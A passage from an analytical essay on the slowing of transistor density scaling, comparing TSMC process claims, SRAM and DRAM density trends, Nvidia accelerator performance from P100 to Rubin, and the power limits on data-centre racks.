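| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03 times, logic | 2028 (planned) |
| A14 | N2 | more than 1.2 times, logic | 2028 (planned) |
| A13 | A14 | 6% less area | 2029 (planned) |

The figures for N2P and A16 come from TSMC's current description of its processes, and the N3E figure comes from TSMC's page on smartphone chips. The N3P figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update*, which covers the company's 2025 symposium. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, found a similar claim for N2, a gain of more than 1.15 times, in TSMC's December 2024 conference paper.

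The stated density gains from N5 in 2020 to N2 in 2025 multiply to 1.92, or one doubling every 5.3 years. The density of Apple's phone chips doubled every 1.9 years between 2013 and 2019. Density growth looks even slower for the announced successors to N2. TSMC (2025) promised a gain of "more than 20%" for A14, and TSMC (2026) added the 6% saving in area for A13. If A14 only just exceeds 20%, logic density will rise about 1.28-fold between 2025 and 2029, a rate at which doubling would take 11 years. TSMC (2026) also announced A12, a version of A14 with its power wiring on the back, but gave no density for it.

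Some of the density gain at 3 nm came from a change in the cells themselves. TSMC lets designers alternate rows of two-fin cells with rows of one-fin cells, which are shorter but carry less current. Angstronomics calculates that N3E reaches about 215 MTr/mm² with this arrangement, 1.56 times the density of N5 and close to TSMC's claim. SemiWiki calculates that TSMC's 3 nm process is only 1.39 times as dense as its 5 nm process when all the cells have two fins. These estimates suggest that about a quarter of N3E's improvement came from using weaker transistors in half of the rows.

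### Nominal density and the density of Apple's chips

Apple's phone chips are a useful check on these numbers because Apple usually adopts TSMC's new processes early and, until recently, published the chips' transistor counts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* compares the nominal density of each process with the density Apple achieved. The table below adds two later chips and the nominal figures from Angstronomics.

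| Process and chip | Nominal, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* | Nominal, Angstronomics | Achieved by Apple | Achieved as a share of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N12 | 28.9 | – | 26.4 | 91% |
| N10 | 52.5 | – | 49.1 | 93% |
| N7 (A12) | 91.2 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 91% |
| N7 (A13) | 91.2 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 99% |
| N5 (A14) | 171.3 | 137.6 | 134.1 | 78% or 97% |
| N5 family (A15) | – | 137.6 | 139 | 101% |
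| 3 nm (A17 Pro) | – | about 215 (N3E) | 183 | 85% |

(All densities are in MTr/mm². The A13 figure assumes a slightly smaller die than the 98 mm² used earlier. With the larger die, the chip achieved 95% of nominal.)

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* concludes from the A14's 78% that chip designers are finding it harder to reach the theoretical density. That conclusion depends on the nominal value of 171.3, the kind of estimate that Angstronomics disputes. The paper cites the Angstronomics article but doesn't adopt its correction. The A14 reached 97% of the measured value of 137.6, so by that measure there was no drop.

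The correction also changes when the slowdown appears. In the paper's table, nominal density rises 88% from N7 to N5 and then only 30% from N5 to N3E. With Angstronomics' figures, the two increases are 52% and 56%, and growth doesn't slow sharply until N2. The total rise from N7 to N3E is about 2.4-fold in both cases, so the choice of figures matters much more for a forecast that starts from N5 than for one that starts from N7.

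The A17 Pro of 2023 does fall short, with 183 MTr/mm², or 85% of N3E's nominal density. The share is probably lower for the 3 nm process that Apple actually used, which TechInsights' *Apple iPhone News* describes as denser than N3E. However, the comparison may be unfair to Apple, because N5's nominal density is for two-fin cells, while N3E's assumes that half the rows have only one fin. If SemiWiki's factor of 1.39 is right, two-fin cells at 3 nm reach about 191 MTr/mm², and the A17 Pro achieved 96% of that.

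The same comparison can't be made for later chips. Apple gave no transistor count for the A18 or A18 Pro, according to Wccftech, and sources disagree on the size of the A18 Pro. TweakTown gives 105 mm², slightly more than the A17 Pro's 103.8 mm², whereas TechInsights' *Apple A18 Pro SoC Digital Floorplan Analysis* reports that it is 3% smaller than the A17 Pro. The A19 Pro, made on N3P, measures 98.6 mm², according to Notebookcheck.

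Apple's first 2 nm phone chip, the A20 Pro, came out in September 2026. Schilling (2026), in *Apple A20 Pro*, reports that its die is the same size as the A19 Pro's, at 8.00 by 12.35 mm, although Apple added to the design. This is consistent with a denser process, but die area alone is not enough to calculate the density.

### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

Bohr's formula leaves out SRAM, and he recommended publishing the SRAM cell size separately. According to WikiChip, this is because the ratio of SRAM to logic varies too much between chips for any single weighting to work. The omission mattered less when SRAM and logic shrank together.

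An SRAM cell normally stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so the pair holds its state as long as the power stays on. The remaining two transistors connect the pair to the wires used to read and write the bit.

The densest cell on N5 covers 0.021 µm². A square millimetre could hold 48 million such cells, or 286 million transistors, about twice the density of N5 logic. A working memory can't reach this density because it also needs circuits to select and read cells. For N2, SemiWiki reports a cell of about 0.0175 µm² and a memory density of 38 million bits per square millimetre (Mb/mm²). If cells filled the whole area, 57 million would fit in a square millimetre, so roughly a third of the area goes to supporting circuits.

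TSMC barely shrank its SRAM cell in the processes between N5 and N2. The first version of its 3 nm process brought little improvement, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* quotes a finding by the website WikiChip Fuse that N3E's cell is identical to N5's. N2 reached 38 Mb/mm², a gain of 20% in the five years after N5, and Intel claims the same density for its competing 18A process. At TSMC's rate, SRAM density would take 19 years to double.

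Logic continued to shrink during those years largely through methods that don't work for SRAM. Angstronomics expects no gain for SRAM from design-technology co-optimisation, which means redesigning the cells and the manufacturing process together. For logic, this has meant removing dummy gates between cells and reducing the number of fins. A dense SRAM cell has little left to remove, because its transistors typically have one fin each already and neighbouring cells share their edges. Finer wiring also helps SRAM less, since WikiChip says the metal pitch does not limit SRAM the way it limits standard cells. The remaining option is to shrink the transistors and the distances between them, but TSMC's reductions in gate pitch slowed after N7. The pitch fell from 90 nm at the 16 nm node to 57 nm at N7, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*.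 It fell only another 6 nm by N5.

As a result, a larger cache raised the average density of the Pentium 4 but no longer reliably does so for newer chips. SRAM on N5 and N3E holds about 190 million cell transistors per square millimetre, if supporting circuits take the same share of the area as on N2. That is well above the 138 million of N5 logic but below the 215 million of the densest N3E logic.

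### Density gains on a mixed die

When the parts of a die shrink at different rates, the overall gain in density is:

Overall gain = 1 / (logic share / logic gain + SRAM share / SRAM gain + analog share / analog gain)

The shares are fractions of the die's area before the change. Suppose a die is half logic and half SRAM, and a new process makes logic 1.6 times as dense but leaves SRAM density unchanged. The logic now takes up 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.3125 of the original area, and the SRAM still takes up 0.5. The same design covers 0.8125 of its former area, so overall density has risen by a factor of 1 / 0.8125 = 1.23.

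Each further improvement in logic density gives less, because SRAM makes up a growing part of the die. After the first step, SRAM takes up 62% of the die, and a second 1.6-fold gain in logic density raises overall density by a factor of only 1.17. The die could never shrink to less than half its original size, however dense the logic became. Designers can avoid part of this limit by putting less SRAM on the die or moving it to a separate one, but the memory then has to go somewhere else in the machine.

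TSMC claims the 1.6-fold gain for N3E. The half-and-half split is also realistic, since Angstronomics reports that TSMC assumes a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog in its estimates for N3E. If analog circuits don't shrink either, half of that die stays the same size, and the overall gain is again 1.23.

The formula also reproduces TSMC's claim of a 1.15 gain for a whole N2P chip, assuming the same mix, a gain of 1.2 in both logic and SRAM, and no gain in analog. TSMC may not have calculated the figure this way, but the agreement suggests that its logic and whole-chip claims are consistent with each other.

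On N5, where SRAM still shrank, the penalty was smaller. TSMC projected that a typical phone chip with 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analog would shrink by 35–40% in area, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*. That is a density gain of 1.54 to 1.67 times, compared with the claimed 1.84 times for logic alone. The transistor density of Apple's chips rose by a factor of 1.49 from the A13 to the A14, or 1.62 from the A12.

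Chips with the largest share of memory shrink the least. Before TSMC began 3 nm production, AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology* estimated that a chip with 70% SRAM and 30% logic would shrink by about 26% at most. Because logic covered only 30% of the die, a reduction that large would realistically require SRAM to shrink too. N3E's SRAM cell is unchanged, so a 1.6-fold gain in logic density would shrink the chip by only 11%.

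### The slow growth of DRAM density

Most of the memory in a training machine is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and uses a single transistor to control access. Manufacturers make DRAM on separate production lines, and TSMC's logic densities don't directly apply to it. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* estimates that DRAM density is growing about twofold per decade, or 7% a year.

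The evidence for this rate is thin, since the post describes its source only as "quick measurements". In the IC Insights figures cited earlier, the number of transistors per DRAM chip grew about 20% a year, or about sixfold per decade. Both estimates could be right if DRAM dies became larger or if progress slowed after IC Insights collected its data, but they are too far apart to use interchangeably.

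Even the slower estimate is faster than the recent trend for SRAM. If the rates of 2020 to 2025 continued for ten years, TSMC's logic would become about 3.7 times as dense and its SRAM about 1.4 times as dense, compared with a doubling for DRAM. A machine that needs a fixed amount of memory would then shrink much less than its logic.

Manufacturers can fit more memory beside a processor by stacking DRAM dies, as they do in HBM, but stacking doesn't reduce the amount of silicon per bit. They also plan 3D DRAM, which instead builds several layers of cells within one die. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* predicts that density will grow much faster if 3D DRAM succeeds, and that 3D DRAM is more likely to keep DRAM improving than the novel memory technologies that looked promising in 2021.

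## Transistor density in AI accelerators

The transistor density of Nvidia's AI processors has doubled about every three years since 2017. The number of 16-bit operations per second from each square millimetre has doubled faster, about every 2.2 years, because Nvidia also got more operations out of each transistor. Performance per chip has risen faster still, but much of that increase came from putting more silicon in each package and switching to numbers with fewer bits, neither of which requires smaller transistors.

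### Six Nvidia processors compared

The table covers Nvidia's leading data-centre processors since 2016. "Dense" rates exclude sparsity, a feature that doubles the quoted speed. One TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

| Processor | Year | Transistors (billion) | Total die area (mm²) | Density (MTr/mm²) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s per mm² | Operations per second per transistor |
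|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | 21.2 | 0.035 | 1,400 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 125 | 0.15 | 5,900 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 312 | 0.38 | 5,800 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 814 | 98 | 990 | 1.2 | 12,400 |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 | about 1,600 | about 130 | 2,250 | about 1.4 | 10,800 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | about 1,600 | about 210 | about 4,000 | about 2.5 | about 11,900 |

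NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) gives the P100's transistor count, area and 32-bit rate, and puts 16-bit arithmetic at up to twice that rate. Larkin's *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (2018) gives 120 TFLOP/s for the V100, but the table uses 125, from NVIDIA's product page. The H100's rate comes from *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The B200's rate is the highest dense 16-bit rate that Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT FutureTech found among NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs up to 2025, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

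The last two rows are less certain, because Nvidia has not published die areas for the B200 or Rubin. Both chips have two main dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each of Rubin's at around 800 mm², and the table uses the same figure for the B200. Lithography machines can't print a die larger than 858 mm², so the B200's density is at least 121 MTr/mm². The same limit gives a minimum of 196 MTr/mm² for Rubin, or less if its transistor count includes the two small input and output dies in the package.

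Rubin's 16-bit rate is also an estimate, based on its 32-bit rate. Unofficial specifications list 2,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin's 32-bit matrix arithmetic, and on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, the 16-bit rate is exactly twice the 32-bit rate.

The transistor counts all exclude memory chips. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, the high-bandwidth memory beside each Rubin processor contains 2.5 trillion transistors, over seven times as many as the processor. At one transistor per bit, 288 GB of DRAM needs about that many. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports Nvidia's count of 220 trillion transistors for a rack of 72 Rubin processors, but the processors account for 24 trillion.

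### How fast density and performance grew

Density rises in steps, mostly when Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process. Its K40 and M40 processors, both made at 28 nm, had 12.9 and 13.3 million transistors per square millimetre. The P100, at 16 nm, nearly doubled that. The V100 came a year later on a refined version of the same process and was only 3% denser. The growth rate therefore depends on the pair of chips chosen:

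| Chips compared | Density: growth per year | Density: doubling period | FLOP/s per mm²: growth per year | FLOP/s per mm²: doubling period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to H100 (2016–2022) | 26% | 3.0 years | 81% | 1.2 years |
| V100 to H100 (2017–2022) | 31% | 2.6 years | 51% | 1.7 years |
| V100 to B200 (2017–2024) | 26% | 3.0 years | 37% | 2.2 years |
| V100 to Rubin (2017–2026) | 26% | 3.0 years | 36% | 2.2 years |
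| H100 to Rubin (2022–2026) | 21% | 3.7 years | 20% | 3.8 years |

One commenter in a forum discussion of AI forecasts estimated that operations per second per unit of area had grown 1.35-fold a year at a fixed number format, with density contributing a factor of about 1.25 a year and chip design about 1.1. The table supports all three figures. From the V100 to the B200, operations per area grew 1.37-fold a year, density 1.26-fold and operations per transistor 1.09-fold.

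If the comparison starts with the P100, transistor density still grows about 1.25-fold a year, but operations per area grew 1.8-fold a year up to the H100, far faster than the commenter's estimate of 1.35-fold. They grew faster because Nvidia introduced tensor cores during that period. The commenter's estimate is the better guide to future growth only if Nvidia makes no comparable invention.

Since the H100, growth in operations per area has slowed to roughly the growth in density. This finding depends on estimated figures for Rubin. Even the density growth may be hard to sustain. The A100 and H100 reached only about 72% of the nominal logic density of TSMC's N7 and N5 processes, as calculated by Angstronomics. Large GPUs need fast transistors and many external connections, both of which take up space. The B200 uses a refined version of the H100's process, yet its density is at least 23%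 higher. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* identifies Rubin's process as TSMC's N3P, and Rubin appears to reach around 90% of that process's nominal density.

Nominal transistor density rose about 1.6-fold between the H100's process and Rubin's, while the density of Nvidia's chips roughly doubled. Chip density grew faster because Nvidia used more of the density that the process allowed, and it has little left to gain by doing so. If chip density had grown only as fast as nominal density, it would have doubled every 5.7 years.

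### Why tensor cores helped so much

An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The chip must also read an instruction, fetch its inputs and store the result. The circuits for these tasks can take up more room than the arithmetic circuits. A tensor core spreads this overhead over many operations by working on whole blocks of numbers.

Each tensor core in the V100 multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third. The result has 16 entries, each of which takes four multiplications and four additions, so the core does 128 operations per cycle. It uses each entry of the two multiplied matrices four times, which reduces traffic to and from on-chip storage.

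PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* works through the total. The V100 has 80 processing blocks with eight tensor cores each, which gives 81,920 operations per cycle. At 1,455 MHz, that comes to nearly 120 TFLOP/s. (The higher figure of 125 implies a clock of about 1,526 MHz.)

Each of the P100's 56 blocks has 64 ordinary cores, which can process 16-bit numbers in pairs, for 256 operations per cycle. A V100 block performs 1,024 using tensor cores. Tensor cores therefore account for a factor of 4 in the 5.9-fold increase in throughput between the two chips, and the extra blocks account for a factor of 1.4. The clock speed hardly changed.

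The gain in actual training was smaller. PC Gamer reports Nvidia's claim that the V100 trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 2.4 times as fast as the P100. Tensor cores speed up matrix multiplication, but not the data movement and other operations that training also involves.

Operations per transistor have risen in two jumps, 4.3-fold with the V100 and 2.1-fold with the H100. They fell slightly from the V100 to the A100, so the entire increase in operations per area came from higher transistor density. Operations per transistor fell again, by 13%, from the H100 to the B200. The average growth of 9% a year since 2017 comes entirely from the H100's redesign, so projecting it forward as a steady trend may be misleading.

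### Larger dies and multi-die packages

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern through a mask, or reticle, onto one part of the wafer at a time. The largest area it can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², which sets the maximum size of an ordinary die. The P100, at 610 mm², was below this limit. When Nvidia announced the V100 a year later, it said it could not build a larger GPU on the V100's manufacturing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Details Volta GV100 GPU, Tesla V100 Accelerator*. The A100 and H100 stayed at about the same size, so die area did not contribute to performance growth between 2017 and 2022.

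With Blackwell, Nvidia got around the limit by putting two dies in one package. It had sold boards with two GPU dies before, such as the K80, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that those dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board. Blackwell's dies have a direct high-speed link, and software can use them as one GPU.

Nvidia built the B200 from two dies near the maximum size, doubling the amount of silicon in the H100. Some other chipmakers split a large die into smaller ones to reduce losses from defects. The B200's 16-bit rate is 2.3 times the H100's, but a factor of 2.0 comes from the additional area. Its rate per square millimetre is only about 16% higher, or 8% higher if each die is the maximum 858 mm².

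Replacing H100s with B200s while keeping the total 16-bit rate the same reduces the number of packages to 44% of the original, but the amount of processor silicon only to about 86%. Combining dies may save circuit board and cabling between packages, but it doesn't reduce the silicon needed for each operation. Counting packages, or "GPUs", therefore overestimates how much the machine has shrunk.

### Splitting a 470-fold gain into four factors

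Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company had raised AI performance about 1,000-fold in eight years. Observers call this trend Huang's law. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, the calculation compares 19 TFLOP/s for the P100 on 16-bit numbers with 20,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity, Blackwell's rate is 10,000. Against the 21.2 TFLOP/s of the faster version of the P100, that is a 472-fold gain, which divides into four factors:

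Performance gain = density gain × die-area gain × gain in 16-bit operations per second per transistor × gain from shorter numbers

| Factor | P100 to B200 (2016–2024) | V100 to B200 (2017–2024) | H100 to B200 (2022–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 5.2 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Total die area | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16-bit operations per second per transistor | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0.87 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
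| All four together | 472 | 80 | 10 |

(Each column starts with the older chip's 16-bit rate and ends with the B200's 4-bit rate. Factors are rounded.)

The headline gain from the P100 to the B200 amounts to 8.9 doublings. Higher density accounts for 2.4 of them, a little over a quarter. Larger area accounts for 1.4, more operations per transistor for 3.0, and shorter numbers for 2.2.

Density's share is larger in a comparison that starts with the V100, which already had tensor cores, and uses 16-bit numbers throughout. Density supplied 2.3 of the remaining 4.2 doublings, or more than half.

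Nvidia has published the increase in transistor count, so the uncertainty about the B200's area affects only how that increase is split between the first two factors, density and area. A larger area would mean a lower density.

### Why number formats can't keep shrinking

Halving the number of bits used to represent each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the same wires and memory can carry twice as many numbers and the circuits that multiply shorter numbers are much smaller. Nvidia's processors went from 32 bits to 16 with the P100, and later to 8 and then 4. Three halvings between 2015 and 2024 would increase speed by about 26% a year, as much as the increase from transistor density.

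Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Even if developers could train good models with single bits, the two halvings would give only another fourfold gain. Gains of a steady 26% a year would reach that limit in six years.

In practice, the limit probably comes sooner. Shorter numbers make calculations less accurate, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the methods for converting numbers to short formats take extra work and often suit only particular kinds of data. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that developers had made most of the easy gains by 2025, with "little or no room to shrink further" below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Training has also benefited less than the headline rates suggest. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that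 developers often train at higher precision than the fastest format a chip supports, because accuracy matters more in training.

Chip designers can also raise 4-bit performance by taking transistors from other kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 performs 14,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits and 4,500 at 8 bits, a ratio of 3.1 instead of the usual 2, but its 16-bit rate is no higher than the B200's. Nvidia cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, and AMD's competing MI355X is 63 times as fast at it. Designers can't repeat this gain once few 64-bit circuits remain.

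Rubin widens the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit performance. SiliconANGLE reports a 4-bit rate of 50,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin, compared with up to 10,000 for Blackwell. The 4-bit rate rose fivefold in two years, while transistor density rose about 1.6-fold and the estimated 16-bit rate 1.8-fold. Using the 4-bit increase to measure miniaturisation would therefore overestimate the growth in density about threefold. NVIDIA attributes Rubin's 4-bit rate partly to hardware that adapts precision as it calculates, so the two 4-bit figures may not be fully comparable.

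### The MIT FutureTech study

Six leading chips are a small sample, and Del Sozzo and colleagues examined a much larger one. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, mostly from Nvidia's documents and two online databases. They then fitted an exponential trend to each specification:

Performance in year t = α·e^(βt)

The logarithm of performance is then a straight line with slope β, which they estimated by ordinary least squares. Annual growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling period is (ln 2)/β. For each GPU they used the highest rate available at a given number of bits, so tensor cores replaced ordinary cores in the data as soon as Nvidia introduced them. GPUs older than the P100 had no 16-bit hardware, so the 16-bit series uses their 32-bit rates.

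| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling period |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 16-bit FLOP/s with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 years |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |

They also fitted trends to the best GPU of each year, and for those 18 chips 16-bit performance doubled every 1.32 years.

The study doesn't divide these gains between density and other causes. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected transistor counts and die sizes but fitted no trends to them. They used die sizes only to work out which chips fall under American export controls, and they could not find a die size for the B300 generation. They say a more detailed analysis would need to show how much of each chip is used for arithmetic and how much for cache, which manufacturers rarely disclose. As a rough estimate from the accelerator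 table, density accounted for just under half of the doublings in 16-bit performance per chip if it grew about 26% a year throughout.

The 1.43-year doubling period also includes two improvements that Nvidia can't repeat. The slowest chip in the data, from 2007, reached 0.35 TFLOP/s and the fastest reached 2,250, a gain of 12.6 doublings in 18 years. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on the P100 accounted for one of those doublings, and the V100's jump in operations per transistor accounted for about two more. Without them, performance would have doubled every 1.9 years. This slower rate still includes growth in total die area, from the small dies of some early chips to today's two-die packages.

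The 102 entries in the sample are also not fully independent. Nvidia sells the same die in several products, and the list includes many variants of the A100. Sixteen model names belong to that generation, some of them built on smaller dies. The study's 90% confidence intervals may therefore be too narrow, because the usual robust standard errors do not correct for correlation between related chips.

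Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates peak rates at the "boost" clock, which a chip can hold only briefly before it exceeds its power limit and heats up. They also note that Nvidia typically disables part of a large die, as with the H100, to work around defects. The transistor count covers the whole die, so a product performs fewer operations per transistor than the full design would, and a change in the share of disabled cores looks like a change in efficiency.

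They doubt that the trends will continue at the same rates, mainly because they see shorter number formats and multi-die packages as short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish. The decomposition above supports this view, since these two factors account for almost all of the gain from the H100 to the B200.

### Comparison with Epoch AI's figures

Epoch AI's earlier analyses found much slower growth. Its 2023 study estimated that 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years, based on 45 processors used to train notable models. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their growth rates of 62% a year at 16 bits and 51% at 32 bits with Epoch AI's 36% and 28%.

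They give two reasons for the difference. First, Epoch AI's sample includes a wider range of manufacturers and designs, which gives Nvidia's data-centre GPUs less weight. Its current dataset covers over 180 accelerators, including Google's TPUs. Second, Epoch AI treats tensor cores separately. Its 32-bit trend covers only ordinary cores, and it reports tensor cores as an additional speed-up, on average 8-fold for 16-bit numbers relative to the same chip's ordinary 32-bit rate.

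The second difference is large enough to change the result for a single pair of chips. The P100 performs 10.6 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The H100's ordinary cores perform about 66 TFLOP/s, which implies a doubling period of 2.3 years, matching Epoch AI's trend. With tensor cores, the H100 performs 495 TFLOP/s in its 32-bit matrix format, and the doubling period falls to 1.1 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues justify combining the two kinds of core on the grounds that designers can reduce one to make room for the other on the same chip. This is a good reason to combine them in a history of what buyers received, but a weaker one for extrapolation, because a line fitted across 2017 treats a single jump as part of a permanent annual growth rate. Epoch AI's separate trend avoids this problem but misses improvements in tensor cores, which do nearly all the arithmetic in training. Measuring growth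 in 16-bit operations per unit area since the V100 avoids both problems, but relies on far fewer chips.

Epoch AI currently estimates that "raw machine learning performance per chip" has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, doubling every 1.5 years. This is close to the MIT result, but the agreement may be partly accidental. The MIT rate covers a longer period and excludes number formats shorter than 16 bits, whereas Epoch AI lists support for shorter formats among the main advances behind its figures. Both rates are for whole chips, so they include growth in die area and would overstate how quickly the silicon needed for a fixed amount of computation shrinks.

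### Memory beside the processor

The MIT study found that memory size and bandwidth (the amount of data memory can deliver per second) grew less than half as fast as 16-bit performance, even though Nvidia switched its best data-centre GPUs to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016. The P100 could perform 29 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it took to read one byte from memory, and the H100 can perform about 300. Unless a program reuses each number many times, much of the H100's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Because of this "memory wall", as Del Sozzo and colleagues call it, further growth in peak rates may do less to reduce the hardware needed for a given training run.

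Memory bandwidth grew faster than computing speed in Rubin, reversing the earlier trend at least for one generation. Rubin's HBM4 memory delivers 22 trillion bytes per second, which NVIDIA says is 2.8 times Blackwell's bandwidth, while its estimated speed on 16-bit operations is only 1.8 times Blackwell's. Rubin can perform about 180 of these operations for each byte it reads. Part of the bandwidth increase comes from HBM4's connection, which is twice as wide as the previous generation's.

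Memory capacity has not kept up with either. Rubin has up to 288 GB, compared with 270 GB for the B300 a year earlier. A training run that needs 100 TB of this memory requires at least 371 B300s or 348 Rubins, only 6% fewer, although each Rubin can do far more arithmetic.

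## Racks, data centres and electrical power

The size of a training machine depends mainly on how much electrical power it needs and how much power engineers can feed into each rack and remove as heat, not on the area of its processor silicon. Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018, filled 256 racks. About 19 of Nvidia's 2024 racks match its 16-bit speed and use between a fifth and a sixth of the power. The largest AI sites have nevertheless grown from 13 MW to roughly 1,000 MW, because their owners added hardware much faster than it became more efficient.

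### What fills a training site

Operators mount processors in servers and stack the servers in racks, which are steel frames about the size of a wardrobe. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a well-documented example. *Summit System Overview* (Papatheodore, 2018) lists 256 compute racks of 18 servers each. Every server held six Nvidia V100 GPUs, two ordinary processors (CPUs) and its own DRAM. WikiChip lists another 40 racks for storage and 18 for network switches, which makes 314 racks.

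Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) gives Summit's floor space as 5,600 square feet (520 m²). The racks, file system and overhead equipment weighed over 340 tons, and 185 miles of fibre-optic cable connected them. Data Center Knowledge reports that Summit occupied 9,000 square feet (836 m²) of data-centre space, which may include equipment around the racks.

A V100 die covers 815 mm², so Summit's 27,648 GPUs contained 22.5 m² of silicon, or 4% of the smaller floor area. Each die is less than a millimetre thick, so all of Summit's GPU dies had a combined volume of less than 23 litres.

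Power is a better guide than silicon area to how much equipment a site needs, since engineers size transformers, cables and cooling systems by it. Epoch AI estimates how a modern AI data centre divides its power at peak load:

| Use | Share of the site's power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as CPUs and connections | 22% |
| Other computing equipment, such as switches between servers | 9% |
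| Cooling, losses in power conversion and lighting | 29% |

(Shares are rounded. They follow from Epoch AI's three overhead factors: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building.)

The estimate is based largely on Nvidia's specifications for one generation of hardware, and Epoch AI notes that some kinds of cooling equipment are up to twice as efficient as others. But GPUs use only part of a site's power, so better processors have a limited effect on the total. By this estimate, if a new GPU did the same work on half the power, the site would use only 29% less power, assuming the other computing equipment stayed the same and cooling and conversion losses fell in proportion to the total.

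Other equipment also takes up much of the rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with connections fast enough for them to work as one large server. Supermicro sells a version with 18 trays of processors, nine trays of switches and eight shelves of power supplies. If each GPU has about 1,600 mm² of silicon, the 72 GPUs have 0.115 m² in total, less than the area of two sheets of A4 paper.

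### Dennard scaling and its end

Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers could make chips denser without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues explained how in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. The gate of a transistor behaves like a small capacitor, which the circuit repeatedly charges and discharges. The power this takes is proportional to:

Power = capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

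Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by k, and divide the voltage by k as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. Four things follow:

- The gate's capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of its insulation. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k.
- The gate holds k² times less charge, and the current that moves this charge falls only by k. The transistor therefore switches k times faster, and the clock frequency can rise by k.
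- Power per transistor changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k².
- The area of a transistor also changes by 1/k².

Power and area fall by the same factor, so power per square millimetre stays constant. With k = 1.4, density doubles, the clock runs 40% faster, and the chip gives off no more heat.

This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and it switches too slowly if designers lower the supply voltage without also lowering that threshold. But lowering the threshold exponentially increases the current that leaks through when the transistor is supposed to be off. By about 2005, leakage was wasting so much power that voltages could no longer fall in step with dimensions. Intel ran into this "power wall" in 2004 and cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, and CPU clock speeds have risen little since.

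If voltage and clock frequency stay fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k cuts its power only by k, while k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Heat per square millimetre then rises by a factor of k, or 1.41 for each doubling of density. If designers also raised the clock frequency by k, as they used to, it would double.

Designers can respond by slowing the clock or by leaving part of the chip idle at any given moment, which engineers call dark silicon. Both reduce the number of operations each transistor performs. Designers can also improve cooling, which works well for a single layer of silicon but is harder when dies are stacked. AI hardware has relied heavily on better cooling, and much of the cooling equipment is outside the chip.

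### Counting racks from power

Once power limits the design, the number of racks a machine needs is:

Racks needed = (operations per second / operations per joule) / watts per rack

The part in brackets is the machine's power in watts. The table below applies the formula to 10^18 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, using Summit's racks and the GB200 NVL72. One PFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second. WikiChip gives 59 kW for a Summit compute rack, slightly above Papatheodore's maximum of 55 kW. Supermicro gives 125–135 kW for the GB200 NVL72, and the table uses 130 kW.

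| | Summit rack (2018) | GB200 NVL72 (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
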